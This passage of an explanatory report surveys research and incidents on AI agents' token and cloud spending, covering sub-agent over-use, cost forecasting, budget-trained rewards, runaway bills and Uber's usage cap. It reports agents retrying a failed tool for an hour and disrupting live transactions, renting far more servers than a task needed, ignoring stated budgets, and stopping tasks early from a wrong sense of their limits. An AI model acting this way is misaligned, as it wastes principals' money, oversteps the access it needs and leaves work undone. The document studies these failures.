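Newer agents adjust the number of helpers to the task. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that coding agents created an average of 6.7 helpers for easy tasks, 7.5 for medium ones and 15.8 for hard ones. Nearly seven for an easy task is far fewer than 50 for a simple question, but may still be more than needed. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that adding more helpers doesn't reliably improve results. Helpers tended to be useful when a task split into nearly independent parts, while a single agent often did better when the steps depended closely on one another.

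*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test. It marked 89 office and research tasks as suitable for helpers and 77 as ones a single agent could handle efficiently, then recorded when each model started helpers.

| Model | Used helpers where suitable | Used helpers where unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 91% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 30% |
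| Kimi K3 | 49% | 17% |
| MiniMax M3 | 20% | 9% |

Both of the 2025 faults appear here on the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol started helpers almost every time, and no less often when they were unnecessary. MiniMax M3 rarely started any. The three models in between distinguished tasks where helpers were useful from tasks where they were unnecessary, but those that avoided more unnecessary helpers also missed more of the useful ones. Across all tasks, access to helpers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's costs by about $4.20 per task and lowered its success rate. For Kimi K3, access lowered costs by 40 cents per task and raised the success rate by 10 percentage points.

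How often a model delegates also depends heavily on the kind of helpers it is offered. When Ding and colleagues offered DeepSeek V4 Flash general-purpose helpers, it used them on 9 percent of the tasks that needed no helpers. When they replaced these with specialists, such as a financial market analyst, the figure rose to 57 percent. Listing specialists seems to encourage the model to use them, even though the principal has said nothing about a budget.

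The way Ding and colleagues marked tasks as suitable for helpers favours delegation, because they aimed to run as much work as possible in parallel and to keep the lead agent's record short. When they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash their own plan for each task, it used helpers almost exactly where they intended. On the tasks it solved with helpers, it needed about 13 percent fewer sequential steps than a single agent, but it cost more than three times as much and its success rate was no higher. A principal in a hurry might approve of that, but one who pays by the token and can wait would call it over-use, even on the tasks marked as suitable for helpers.

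## Whether agents can forecast their costs and learn to keep to a budget

A principal who writes "use what you need" leaves the agent to work out what it needs. Some tasks, such as fixing a bug with a reliable test, hardly require a forecast. Forecasts matter when the work is going badly, because the agent must then judge how much more it would need to finish and how likely it is to succeed.

Errors in those two judgements can make continuing look worthwhile when it isn't. Suppose again that a fix is worth $5 to the principal. An agent that expects to finish for 50 cents, with a 70 percent chance of success, expects an average gain of $3 from continuing. If finishing really costs $2 and the chance is 30 percent, continuing loses the principal 50 cents on average. This agent would overspend even if it cared only about the principal's interests. Open-ended permission therefore depends on the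 agent knowing a good deal about its own future work.

### Estimates before the work starts

Bai and colleagues had eight models inspect 500 software problems and estimate, stage by stage, how many tokens they would use, without attempting a fix. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, so even the best estimates accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the job, while GPT-5.2's estimate used less than 6 percent as many tokens as its work on the job.

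To set an explicit budget, the principal has to forecast how much a task will use, and may do no better than the agent. The benchmark includes experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a professional developer, and these estimates were also weak predictors of token use. About 11 percent of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

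Records of past runs don't help much before a task starts either. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained a small statistical predictor on such records. Before GPT-5.4 started a coding task, the predictor's estimate was off by 144,000 tokens on average, compared with 152,000 for the model's own estimate. Some of this error is probably unavoidable because repeated runs of one task can differ so much, and anyone who sets a budget for a single task is partly guessing.

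### Stopping a recorded run to ask what remains

An agent learns more as it works, so its later estimates should be better. *BAGEN* tests this by replaying recorded runs. The agent first does the task without a budget, while software logs each turn and the tokens it used. The researchers then show the same model the record up to a given turn, including the tokens used so far, and ask how many more it will need to finish within a stated limit. The model must answer with a range or "impossible". They repeat this for every turn but the last, or for a sample of turns in long coding runs. Because the questions come after the run, they can't affect what the agent does or how many tokens the run uses.

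When a run did succeed, a range from *L* to *H* scores nothing if it misses the true remaining cost *R*. If it contains *R*, the score is

1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose a run will use 1,000 more tokens. A predicted range of 900 to 1,200 contains the true figure and is 300 wide, which is 30% of that figure, so it scores 0.7. A range of 500 to 1,500 also contains the true figure, but it scores zero because its width equals that figure. A range of 600 to 950 scores zero because it doesn't contain the true figure. An answer of "impossible" also scores zero.

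The study used four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems, with up to 160 turns.
- Warehouse, a simulated electronics distributor built on real sales data, with limits on money, weeks and storage space.

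Each model did 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 on each of the others. For successful runs, the table gives the share of forecasts whose range contained the true remaining cost.

| Model | Sokoban | Search-R1 | SWE-bench | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36.0% | 21.4% | 44.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% | 36.5% | 22.3% | 17.3% |
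| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 17.3% |

These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The instructions called for the tightest range that still contained the true cost, without specifying a confidence level. Ouyang and colleagues asked for ranges that should be right 90 percent of the time. The models' ranges were right 52.7 percent of the time before a task and 77.0 percent when forecasting the remaining cost partway through. The models were still overconfident partway through, but the increase shows that estimates can improve once there is some work to judge from.

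The direction of the errors in *BAGEN* is harder to explain away. In all 20 pairings of a model with an environment, models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Within an environment, weaker models were more optimistic.

Skill at the task was also only weakly correlated with skill at forecasting (about 0.35). On Search-R1, Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, but Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct range more often. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent that does good work will also forecast its costs accurately.

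### Recognising a hopeless run

The models were slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget was used. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the verdicts could save money. The researchers calculated that automatically ending each run at the model's first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

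Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 40 of them fail. If the rule halves the spending on failures but loses three successes, the principal saves about $20. The rule is then a net gain only if each success is worth less than about $7.

The overall figures also hide large differences between environments:

| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs, across the five models | Forecasts on successful runs that wrongly said "impossible" |
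|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

Warehouse produced the largest savings and most of the false alarms, but it is the least natural of the four tests. Running a business has no clear point of success or failure, so the researchers chose a cash target and resource limits after each run, and set them so that the run had missed half of these combinations. When a model answered "impossible" in this test, it was doubting a target the agent had never been pursuing. The coding result is more relevant to most principals and looks better, since no model raised a false alarm. But the models caught only some of the failures (Opus 4.7 caught 7 of 18), and the savings leave out the cost of asking the model for a forecast at every turn.

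An outside predictor avoids most of that overhead. Ouyang and colleagues' predictor takes about 33 milliseconds of computing per run and doesn't call a language model. Partway through a task, its 90 percent ranges contained the true remaining cost 91.2 percent of the time. On 288 recorded coding runs, stopping according to its forecasts used 21.3 percent fewer tokens than a fixed cap, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. Some of those runs presumably ended in failure, so this doesn't show that as many tasks were solved.

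The predictor also needs records of similar work. On a new kind of task, its forecasts of the remaining cost had 47 percent more error than the models' own forecasts, but after 20 example tasks they had 15 percent less. A log of past runs is probably a better source of forecasts than the agent for a principal who delegates the same sort of job every week, though the agent's optimistic estimate may be the only one available for a one-off job.

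### Training a model to forecast

*BAGEN* also tried to teach forecasting to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using a simpler version of Sokoban. Training started with correct answers, then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the higher-scoring ones become more likely.

The model quickly learned to tell whether success was still possible. Its accuracy rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent in the first stage, on a test where success was possible in half the cases. Forecasting the cost was harder. The share of predicted ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5 percent to 37 percent after the first stage and 47 percent after the second, and the midpoint of the range was still typically off by 28 percent.

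The scoring rule is probably part of the reason the figure is only 47 percent, which the study presents as evidence that precise forecasting is still out of reach. Suppose the remaining cost is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500 tokens, and a model knows this. Its best answer under the rule is a range from about 960 to 1,500, which scores 0.30 on average but contains the true cost only 54 percent of the time. The full range of 500 to 1,500 always contains the true cost but scores only 0.09. Reinforcement learning with this rule therefore teaches a model to give ranges narrower than its real uncertainty. After training instead on ranges extending 500 tokens either side of the true cost, the model gave ranges that contained the true cost 85 to 90 percent of the time, though their midpoints were typically off by about two thirds.

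The same model was also trained separately on other tasks. It reached 78.5 percent coverage for costs in Warehouse and 56.7 percent for tokens in Search-R1, but it never produced a correct range on SWE-bench, which tests the coding work that principals would most like forecasts for. Models trained on one task kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score when tested on another, so this training has so far produced forecasters only for particular tasks.

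### Rewards that depend on the stated budget

An agent may be able to keep to a budget without accurately forecasting how much it will use, much as a shopper can stay within $50 without predicting the bill. Lamb and colleagues directly trained agents built on Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to keep to a budget. The agents mostly worked in AppWorld, where an agent writes short Python programs to do everyday tasks across simulated apps. The researchers trained separate agents for budgets of steps, tool calls and tokens, and varied the size of the budget from one task to the next.

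Ordinary training gives an agent a reward of 1 for solving a task and 0 for failing. Lamb and colleagues adjusted that reward based on the agent's spending divided by its stated budget, so going five steps over is 25 percent over on a budget of 20 but 50 percent over on a budget of 10. They compared ten such rewards, and the table shows what three of them and the ordinary reward would give on a budget of 20 steps.

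| Reward | Solved in 15 steps | Failed in 15 steps | Solved in 25 steps | Failed in 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate: no credit over budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg: fixed penalty over budget | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate: penalty grows with the excess | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | −0.24 |

During training, the agent attempts the same task eight times with the same budget. The software compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight and makes the actions in attempts that scored above it more likely. The ordinary reward is the same for a solution in 25 steps as for one in 15, so training doesn't teach the agent to heed the budget, even though every prompt states it.

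The results fit this. Agents that received ordinary training solved more tasks than untrained ones and spent more on harder tasks, but they spent about the same whatever budget they saw. Their prompts included advice to combine several tool calls in one step to save steps, yet they made about one call per step. Agents trained on the better budget-dependent rewards combined more calls when the budget was tighter, making about 1.9 per step with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32.

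Before training, the larger model successfully finished only 37 percent of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19 percent. The larger model stayed within its token budget less than half the time. Agents trained with the better rewards stayed within budget more often, and succeeded within budget more often, than untrained or ordinarily trained agents. This held for both models and all three resources. In AppWorld, the gains extended to budgets that the agents had not seen in training.

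No reward was best on every measure. Gate-Neg generally produced the highest compliance, but its success within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best reward at each budget. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the fixed penalty makes agents hesitate near the limit, which would leave the principal's budget under-used. Gate's average shortfall was 3.3 points. The smallest, 2.9 points, came from Dual, a reward that combines a penalty for the size of the excess with one that rises if the agent breaks a particular budget too often. The difference between Dual and Gate means little, because retraining with one of the other rewards from a different random start changed the results by around ten points at some budgets.

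Cutting runs off at the limit during training worked less well than Gate, which lets runs finish but gives no credit to those that exceed the limit. The average shortfall was 7.6 points with cutoffs and 3.3 with Gate. If software always stops an agent at the limit, the agent gets no training on what happens beyond it. Enforcing the limit can protect the principal's money, but withholding credit seems to be a better way to teach an agent to budget.

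These results fit Ramp's suggestion that its coding agents ignored their budgets because training had never rewarded frugality. Some developers already train models to respond to limits. According to Lamb and colleagues, the makers of Kimi K3 used a fixed penalty like Gate-Neg's to produce different effort levels. Such training does not replace an enforced cap. The trained agents still overran some budgets, and Lamb and colleagues say a strict limit requires a cutoff.

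### Spending a budget on the right things

An agent can stay within its budget and still spend it badly. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested this by giving an agent a budget of three reusable tools for a series of 60 tasks. Three of the eight task types made up about 85 percent of the tasks, and the other five were rare. A tool earned a point on the task for which the agent made it and on every later task of that type, so the agent did best to save its tools for the common types. It didn't know which types were common, and each series was arranged so that a rare type appeared among the first three tasks.

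Wang and Xu presented the same series in four ways. In the first and most abstract, the agent drew coloured balls and chose which colours to keep. In the second, it saw mathematical problems and claimed a type without writing any code. In the third, it had to write code to claim a type, but nobody checked the code. In the fourth, it had to write a script that worked. The table shows the share of each model's choices that went to a type it was seeing for the first time, before it had evidence that the type was common.

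| Model | Coloured balls | Problems, no code | Unchecked code | Working script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

The models mostly waited for a colour to recur before keeping it, but nearly all the scripts they wrote were for types they had not seen before. The choice was the same in both cases, so a model's good judgement in a simple game is weak evidence of how it will spend a budget at work. Wang and Xu suspect, but did not test, that coding training is responsible, because it usually consists of unrelated problems in which a tool made for one is never useful for another.

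Choosing early was less foolish than it looks in the table. An agent that knows only that there are eight types earns 37.0 points on average by waiting for a second appearance and 36.7 by choosing at first sight. The gap was wider on the series Wang and Xu used, 43.0 against 34.6, because they made the common types much more common than the rest and placed a rare one near the start. The strong evidence is that each model behaved very differently when the same choice involved code.

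Waiting for evidence didn't guarantee restraint either. In another test, Haiku 4.5 could make up to five tools but had to give up 24 points for each, so almost none were worth having. When it had to write code, it kept building tools right away and lost 69 points on average. In the ball game it usually waited, but still lost 62. GPT-5.4-mini made too few tools in some versions of the test. It claimed none in 17 of 24 series of problems without code, and wrote no script in 13 of 24 when the scripts had to work. Both GPT models ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made their choices worse.

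Training on the abstract game didn't solve the problem. Wang and Xu trained an open 14-billion-parameter coding model on the coloured balls, and the share of choices it made at first sight fell from 74 to 6 percent. The full improvement carried over when coins or arrows replaced the balls, but none of it carried over to mathematical problems, even when the model didn't have to write code.

The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained did better on unfamiliar work, keeping much of their advantage on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. But they still acted by writing Python step by step, as they had in training, so budgeting skill may carry over to new tasks more easily than to new ways of acting. A principal choosing an agent for its budgeting should test it on the kind of work it will do, with the tools it will use.

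## Runaway bills, and Uber's change from open use to a monthly limit

Most users, unlike researchers, don't expect to pay for some wasted runs, and they may first learn of a problem from the bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases in which agents built on open-source software ran up costs that their users hadn't intended.

### A catalogue of overruns

The cases date from 2023 to 2026 and come from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report faults. Khan, who also built software that caps agents' spending, searched the fault reports of 21 projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Each project had at least 1,000 stars, the site's measure of popularity. A case counts as confirmed if a user reported an overrun with symptoms that could be reproduced, even without an audited bill.

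Another 47 entries document the same weakness without a confirmed incident. In 28 of them, a maintainer acknowledged a gap in the software. In 14, a user asked for a budget feature, and the other five were borderline. Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism, so the counts that follow include entries without a confirmed incident.

Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. A step fails, and the software or the agent tries it again and pays again. In 11 entries, an agent delegated work to other agents, which may then check a shared balance at the same moment. If $10 remains and two agents each check it before making an $8 call, both find enough money and together they spend $16. In 12 entries, the framework had no reliable function for setting an overall budget. The rest include 22 entries where costs were hard to see and 13 where the text sent to the model kept growing. In one of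 those, a component that monitored the agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

These counts are rough, because when a second person sorted the entries independently, agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Few of the mechanisms depend much on how the user worded the task. Someone who tells an agent to use what it needs hasn't agreed to pay for the same failed step hundreds of times, and stating a budget in the instructions wouldn't fix the fault. Khan argues that a working cap would have limited the loss whatever started it. That seems right, since the lack of a cap let the spending continue after the fault set it off.

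Most of the recorded losses were modest. One user reported the largest, about $2,150, which dominates the catalogue's total. Another user lost $235 in four days to a fault that made Claude Code repeatedly condense its own conversation. Developers patched the fault within two days of the report.

The catalogue can't show how often agents overrun, because nobody reports a run that cost what it should. The 63 cases would mean that about one run in 160 went wrong if they came from 10,000 runs, but about one in 160,000 if they came from 10 million. Khan also chose projects partly because they had a budget setting or a complaint about runaway costs, and kept reports because they described such problems, so the catalogue was certain to contain overruns. The counts by mechanism have a similar weakness, because the search terms included "infinite loop" and "recursion". Entries doubled from 25 in 2024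 to 52 in 2025, but many more people were using agents by then, so the increase doesn't show that a given run became more likely to overrun.

Khan also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid. This is weak evidence about prevention, because there is nothing to report when software prevents an overrun.

To reduce the selection problem, Khan examined 20 more projects chosen by popularity, without requiring any sign of budget trouble. Of the 186 reports Khan read closely, 63 seemed to qualify (the same number as before, by coincidence), and they came from 12 of the 20 projects. So the problem is not confined to a few badly written programs, but the share of runs that go wrong remains unknown.

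### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

Public fault reports probably miss many of the largest losses, because a company has little reason to describe an expensive accident on GitHub. One such accident became public through *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, and Pogorelec's news story *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells it in detail.

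An unnamed global financial-services company had an agent that reconciled anomalies in its accounting ledger and could read and write to its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted null value (an entry that normally marks missing data) and called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the tool failed. Instead of stopping or asking a person for help, the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

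That is about $3.30 a call and more than four calls a second. Many calls were probably running at once, because an agent that waited for each reply before trying again could hardly keep up that pace. A person would have had to notice within minutes to save most of the money.

A software fault started the loop, but it cost $50,000 because nothing was in place to stop it. Churchill, whose company Workloft runs its own agents, suggests that a rate limit might have halted the agent after 200 calls. At the loop's average pace and price per call, those 200 calls would have taken less than a minute and cost about $670.

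A spending alert would have been a poor substitute. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud logs a call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. A company that watches only its spending would learn of an hour-long loop well after it had ended.

Churchill also blames vague permission, because nobody had told the agent what going too far would look like.

A stated budget would probably not have limited the spending, since Nabi and colleagues' agents and Ramp's coding agents largely ignored theirs. An instruction to stop and call a person whenever a tool fails looks more promising, since an agent can recognise a failed tool more easily than it can track its spending.

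The criticism is stronger for access. Churchill argues that the agent only needed to read ledgers and, at most, propose changes for someone else to apply. Permission to write directly to the databases let a wasteful loop disrupt real transactions. A spending cap wouldn't have prevented that, because the agent could have altered live records in its first few calls.

### A wallet that refilled itself

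*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the Atlanta software company Maxio, spent a weekend building software with Claude, partly from his phone. He paid from a token wallet that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. At dinner he looked at his usage dashboard and found that the weekend's work had cost $1,000, even though nothing had broken.

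An empty prepaid wallet would normally stop the agent, but automatic refills turned a fixed sum into something close to open-ended permission, because Jenkins didn't have to approve each one. Turning off the refills might not have helped much, since a full wallet would have let the agent spend the same $1,000 over the weekend. Refills of $50 that he had to approve on his phone would have given him up to 20 chances to stop the spending.

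Vague permission mattered more here than in the accounting case, though much of the vagueness was in the conversation. Jenkins blames the agent's mistakes and his own choice of expensive models, but also his habit of encouraging the agent in a direction and later deciding he didn't want the result. He therefore spent some of the money finding out what he wanted. A fully informed principal would have skipped that work, but it is hard to call all of it over-use by the agent.

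Many of Maxio's staff need approval to exceed their limits, but Jenkins has no limit. He told Lichtenberg that he used this freedom to explore what the tools could do. After the dinner, he kept the expensive models for strategic planning, gave simple work to cheaper ones, and made the agent answer in short, blunt sentences. He estimates that the blunt answers cut token use by 70 percent.

An agent can also overspend by choosing far more equipment than a job needs. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent asked to scan a hobbyists' computer network rented five large servers from Amazon, each with 48 virtual processors. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. If this account from a small news site is right, it is a clearer example of over-use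 under open-ended permission than either of the others, because the agent misjudged what the task needed and could rent the servers without a spending limit or a person's approval.

### Uber's budget lasts four months

Uber's overrun came from thousands of employees using agents at once. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *大厂让程序员卷AI，4个月烧掉全年预算，CTO懵了* (2026) that Uber gave its engineers Claude Code in December 2025 and spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in the first four months of the year.

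Uber had encouraged this. Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* that an internal leaderboard ranked teams by total use of AI tools. A team could climb it by using more tokens, whether or not the tokens produced anything useful.

虎嗅网 puts the cost at $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month and reports that 95 percent of engineers use the tools every month. Its estimate of $24 million for the four months assumes 6,000 engineers at $1,000 a month each. The total is rough because Uber hasn't published its AI budget.

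Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool. In June, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) quoted a spokesperson confirming the limit. Uber had introduced it "in recent months", and it covers only agentic coding software such as Claude Code and Cursor. According to 江瀚视野 (2026), in *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*, employees can track their use on an internal dashboard and apply to exceed the limit in special cases.

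The limit is generous. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, a commentary on the Bloomberg story, calculates that an engineer who reached the limit on two tools would cost Uber $36,000 a year, about 11 percent of the median pay for its American software engineers. Willison, a heavy user, uses about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of two providers, which would be well under the limit.

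A limit per person also does little to control the company's total spending. If 6,000 engineers each spent $3,000 a month across two tools, Uber would pay $18 million a month, three times the rate that 虎嗅网 estimates for the months when the budget ran out. The limit protects Uber from a runaway agent or an extravagant employee, but to stay within an annual budget, Uber also needs most people to spend far less than their limit.

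### What Uber got for the money

Uber's executives gave different accounts of the benefits. Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said it was hard to connect the rising use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, though he added that Uber might be shipping more. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive, said the tools were creating "employees with superpowers" and that autonomous agents built about 10 percent of the company's committed code.

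Neither remark shows whether the spending was over-use. Macdonald described a missing measurement, but the benefits could exist without it. Khosrowshahi's 10 percent measures output, not whether customers wanted the code. Going over budget doesn't show over-use either. Willison points out that Uber would have set its 2026 budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. If Uber had known, it might have budgeted more.

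### Spending since June

In *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026), Uber says that weekly users of its agents rose sevenfold from February to August and weekly requests rose 9.4-fold, while total AI spending had been roughly stable since April. The abstract of a November talk at QCon San Francisco, *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026), gives May as the start of the stable period.

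Uber measures the growth in use from February but the stability of spending from April, which makes the achievement look larger than it may be. Its chart shows that costs rose overall between February and August. For a fixed model, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34 percent from its peak. That fall can't offset a ninefold rise in requests, so some of the rise probably came before spending levelled off, and cheaper models may account for some of the rest.

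Uber credits the result to making agents more efficient. It calculates total spending by multiplying six numbers: users, sessions per user, turns per session, requests the agent makes per turn, tokens per request, and price per token. Small savings therefore compound. For example, cutting turns, requests and tokens by 20 percent each would reduce the cost of a session to 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of what it was. Uber wants the number of users and the sessions per user to keep growing.

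*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) lists some of Uber's cost-cutting measures. Uber sends smaller tasks to cheaper models and shows engineers the running cost of a session as they work. It limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens of context, even with models that can handle a million. It also caches recently processed text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often pause for more than five minutes and Uber would otherwise pay to process the text again.

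None of this shows what the $1,500 limit achieved. Uber introduced it around the time spending levelled off, but was also changing models, caches and displays. The limit may also not cover a growing part of the work, since automated agents now start many sessions without an employee. Uber has published nothing about whether the limit led employees to give up useful tasks.

### Why Uber says little about discretion

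Uber's leaderboard gave staff a reason to use the tools even where the benefit was doubtful, and the company paid, as the experimenters did for the free lunches. Uber's experience therefore doesn't prove that open-ended permission alone makes people overspend. A fair test of discretion would give some teams open access with no ranking or pressure to adopt the tools, and compare the value of their work with that of teams on a budget.

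More employees also started using agents at the same time, and the agents took on longer jobs, so spending would have risen even if every employee had used the tools wisely. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that a company that rewards token use should expect to pay for a lot of tokens.

Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, now says the era of "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, is ending (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*).

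### Other companies

Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta and AT&T have also capped employees' AI use and that Amazon scrapped a usage leaderboard. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without caps. Like Uber, Amazon is a doubtful test of discretion because it had a leaderboard.

Going over budget appears to be common. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the AI security company WitnessAI in which 68 percent of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. Unlike Khan's catalogue, a survey can give a rate, but this one counts companies with at least one overrun. A project can also exceed a poor forecast and still be worth what it cost.

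Public examples of a company loosening a cap are hard to find, and the nearest cases are partial. Jenkins keeps his own budget unlimited so that he can experiment. Uber allows exceptions and wants more people to use agents more often, while trying to make each session cheaper. The shortage of examples doesn't show that open use fails, because a company whose employees use agents freely and sensibly has no shocking bill for reporters to write about.

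## Budget features on sale now, and how to choose the number

Uber's monthly limit caps what one employee can spend, but a single faulty run can still use up the whole $1,500. To limit one task, a principal needs a budget for that task. Anthropic offers an advisory budget, which the model can exceed, and OpenAI publishes code for an enforced one, which blocks any model call that would exceed it. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, lets users limit a run by money, tokens or working time. According to Docker's *Budget*, a run that crosses a limit stops with a message naming that limit, but runs have no limit unless someone sets one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Docker all leave the choice of number to the user.

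### A countdown for the model

Anthropic launched task budgets as a public beta alongside its model Claude Opus 4.7. The developer states a total number of tokens, and Anthropic's servers insert a marker into the conversation showing how many are left. In Anthropic's example of a security audit, the countdown falls from 100,000 tokens to about 95,000 after the first tool call, 88,200 after the second and 81,000 after the final report.

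The principal pays for more than the 19,000 tokens the countdown records. Over the three requests, the developer's software sends about 20,800 tokens and the model generates 15,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the audit would cost about 38 cents without any discount for repeated text. On a longer run, the software resends more history with every request, so the cost per counted token rises.

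A task budget covers everything the model does in response to one user message. If the budget runs out and the user replies "Continue", a new budget starts, but for now any earlier conversation still in the context counts against it. The user may therefore have to raise the total to leave any budget for new work.

Only the model receives the countdown, so developers have to add up the spending themselves. Anthropic warns them not to lower the remaining figure by hand while also resending the full history. Doing both counts the same tokens twice, and the model wraps up before it has used its real budget.

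The model may also run over its total, for example to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. Anthropic recommends adding an enforced limit on output, but that limit applies to each request separately. A developer who allows 64,000 tokens per request has allowed 3.2 million over 50 requests. Even together, the two settings don't enforce a cap on the whole run, so a loop of many short requests could continue without either one stopping it.

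A tight limit on each request can end it before the model answers, because the model's reasoning counts toward the limit. The principal then pays for reasoning that nobody can read.

The smallest budget the system accepts is 20,000 tokens, which may lead Claude to refuse a long coding job or cut it short. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for another cause.

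Anthropic advises choosing a total by running a representative sample of tasks with no budget, recording how many tokens each one uses, and starting at the 99th percentile, the amount that 99 runs in 100 stay within. Developers can then test higher and lower totals. The sample has to be large, because with only 100 runs the 99th percentile depends on the one or two that used the most tokens. Developers also need to measure again when they change models, because models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Opus 4.7 can use up to 35 percent more tokens than its predecessor for the same input.

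Anthropic's documentation gives no measurements of how much task budgets save or how they affect the quality of the work. The feature also doesn't work in Claude Code, which accounts for much of Uber's AI spending.

### Models that hurry as their context fills

A model can cut its work short because it has estimated a limit wrongly. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this happening in Devin, the company's coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, the most text a model can take in at once, though it often had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

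Cognition first tried telling the model not to wrap up early, and had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It got better results by switching on a window of 1 million tokens but capping use at 200,000, after which the model behaved normally. Sonnet 4.5's ordinary window was also 200,000 tokens, so only the limit the model was working from had changed.

Cognition gives no counts or success rates for this comparison, but Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also reports that Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit. In longer tests, summarising the earlier conversation wasn't enough to fix this, so Anthropic had to start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one.

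The same awareness could also increase spending. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes when its context window was shorter and sometimes used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem.

The behaviour is rarer in newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session or trims its own work, most often when the software shows it how many tokens remain. Anthropic advises developers to hide this count where they can, and otherwise to tell the model it has plenty of room.

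That advice is in some tension with a product built on a countdown, although the two counts have different purposes. A model that stops because its context is filling up may leave out work the principal would gladly have paid for, whereas one that stops because its task budget is running out is doing what the principal asked, provided the budget was sensible. But the model receives a falling token count in both cases and could overreact to either.

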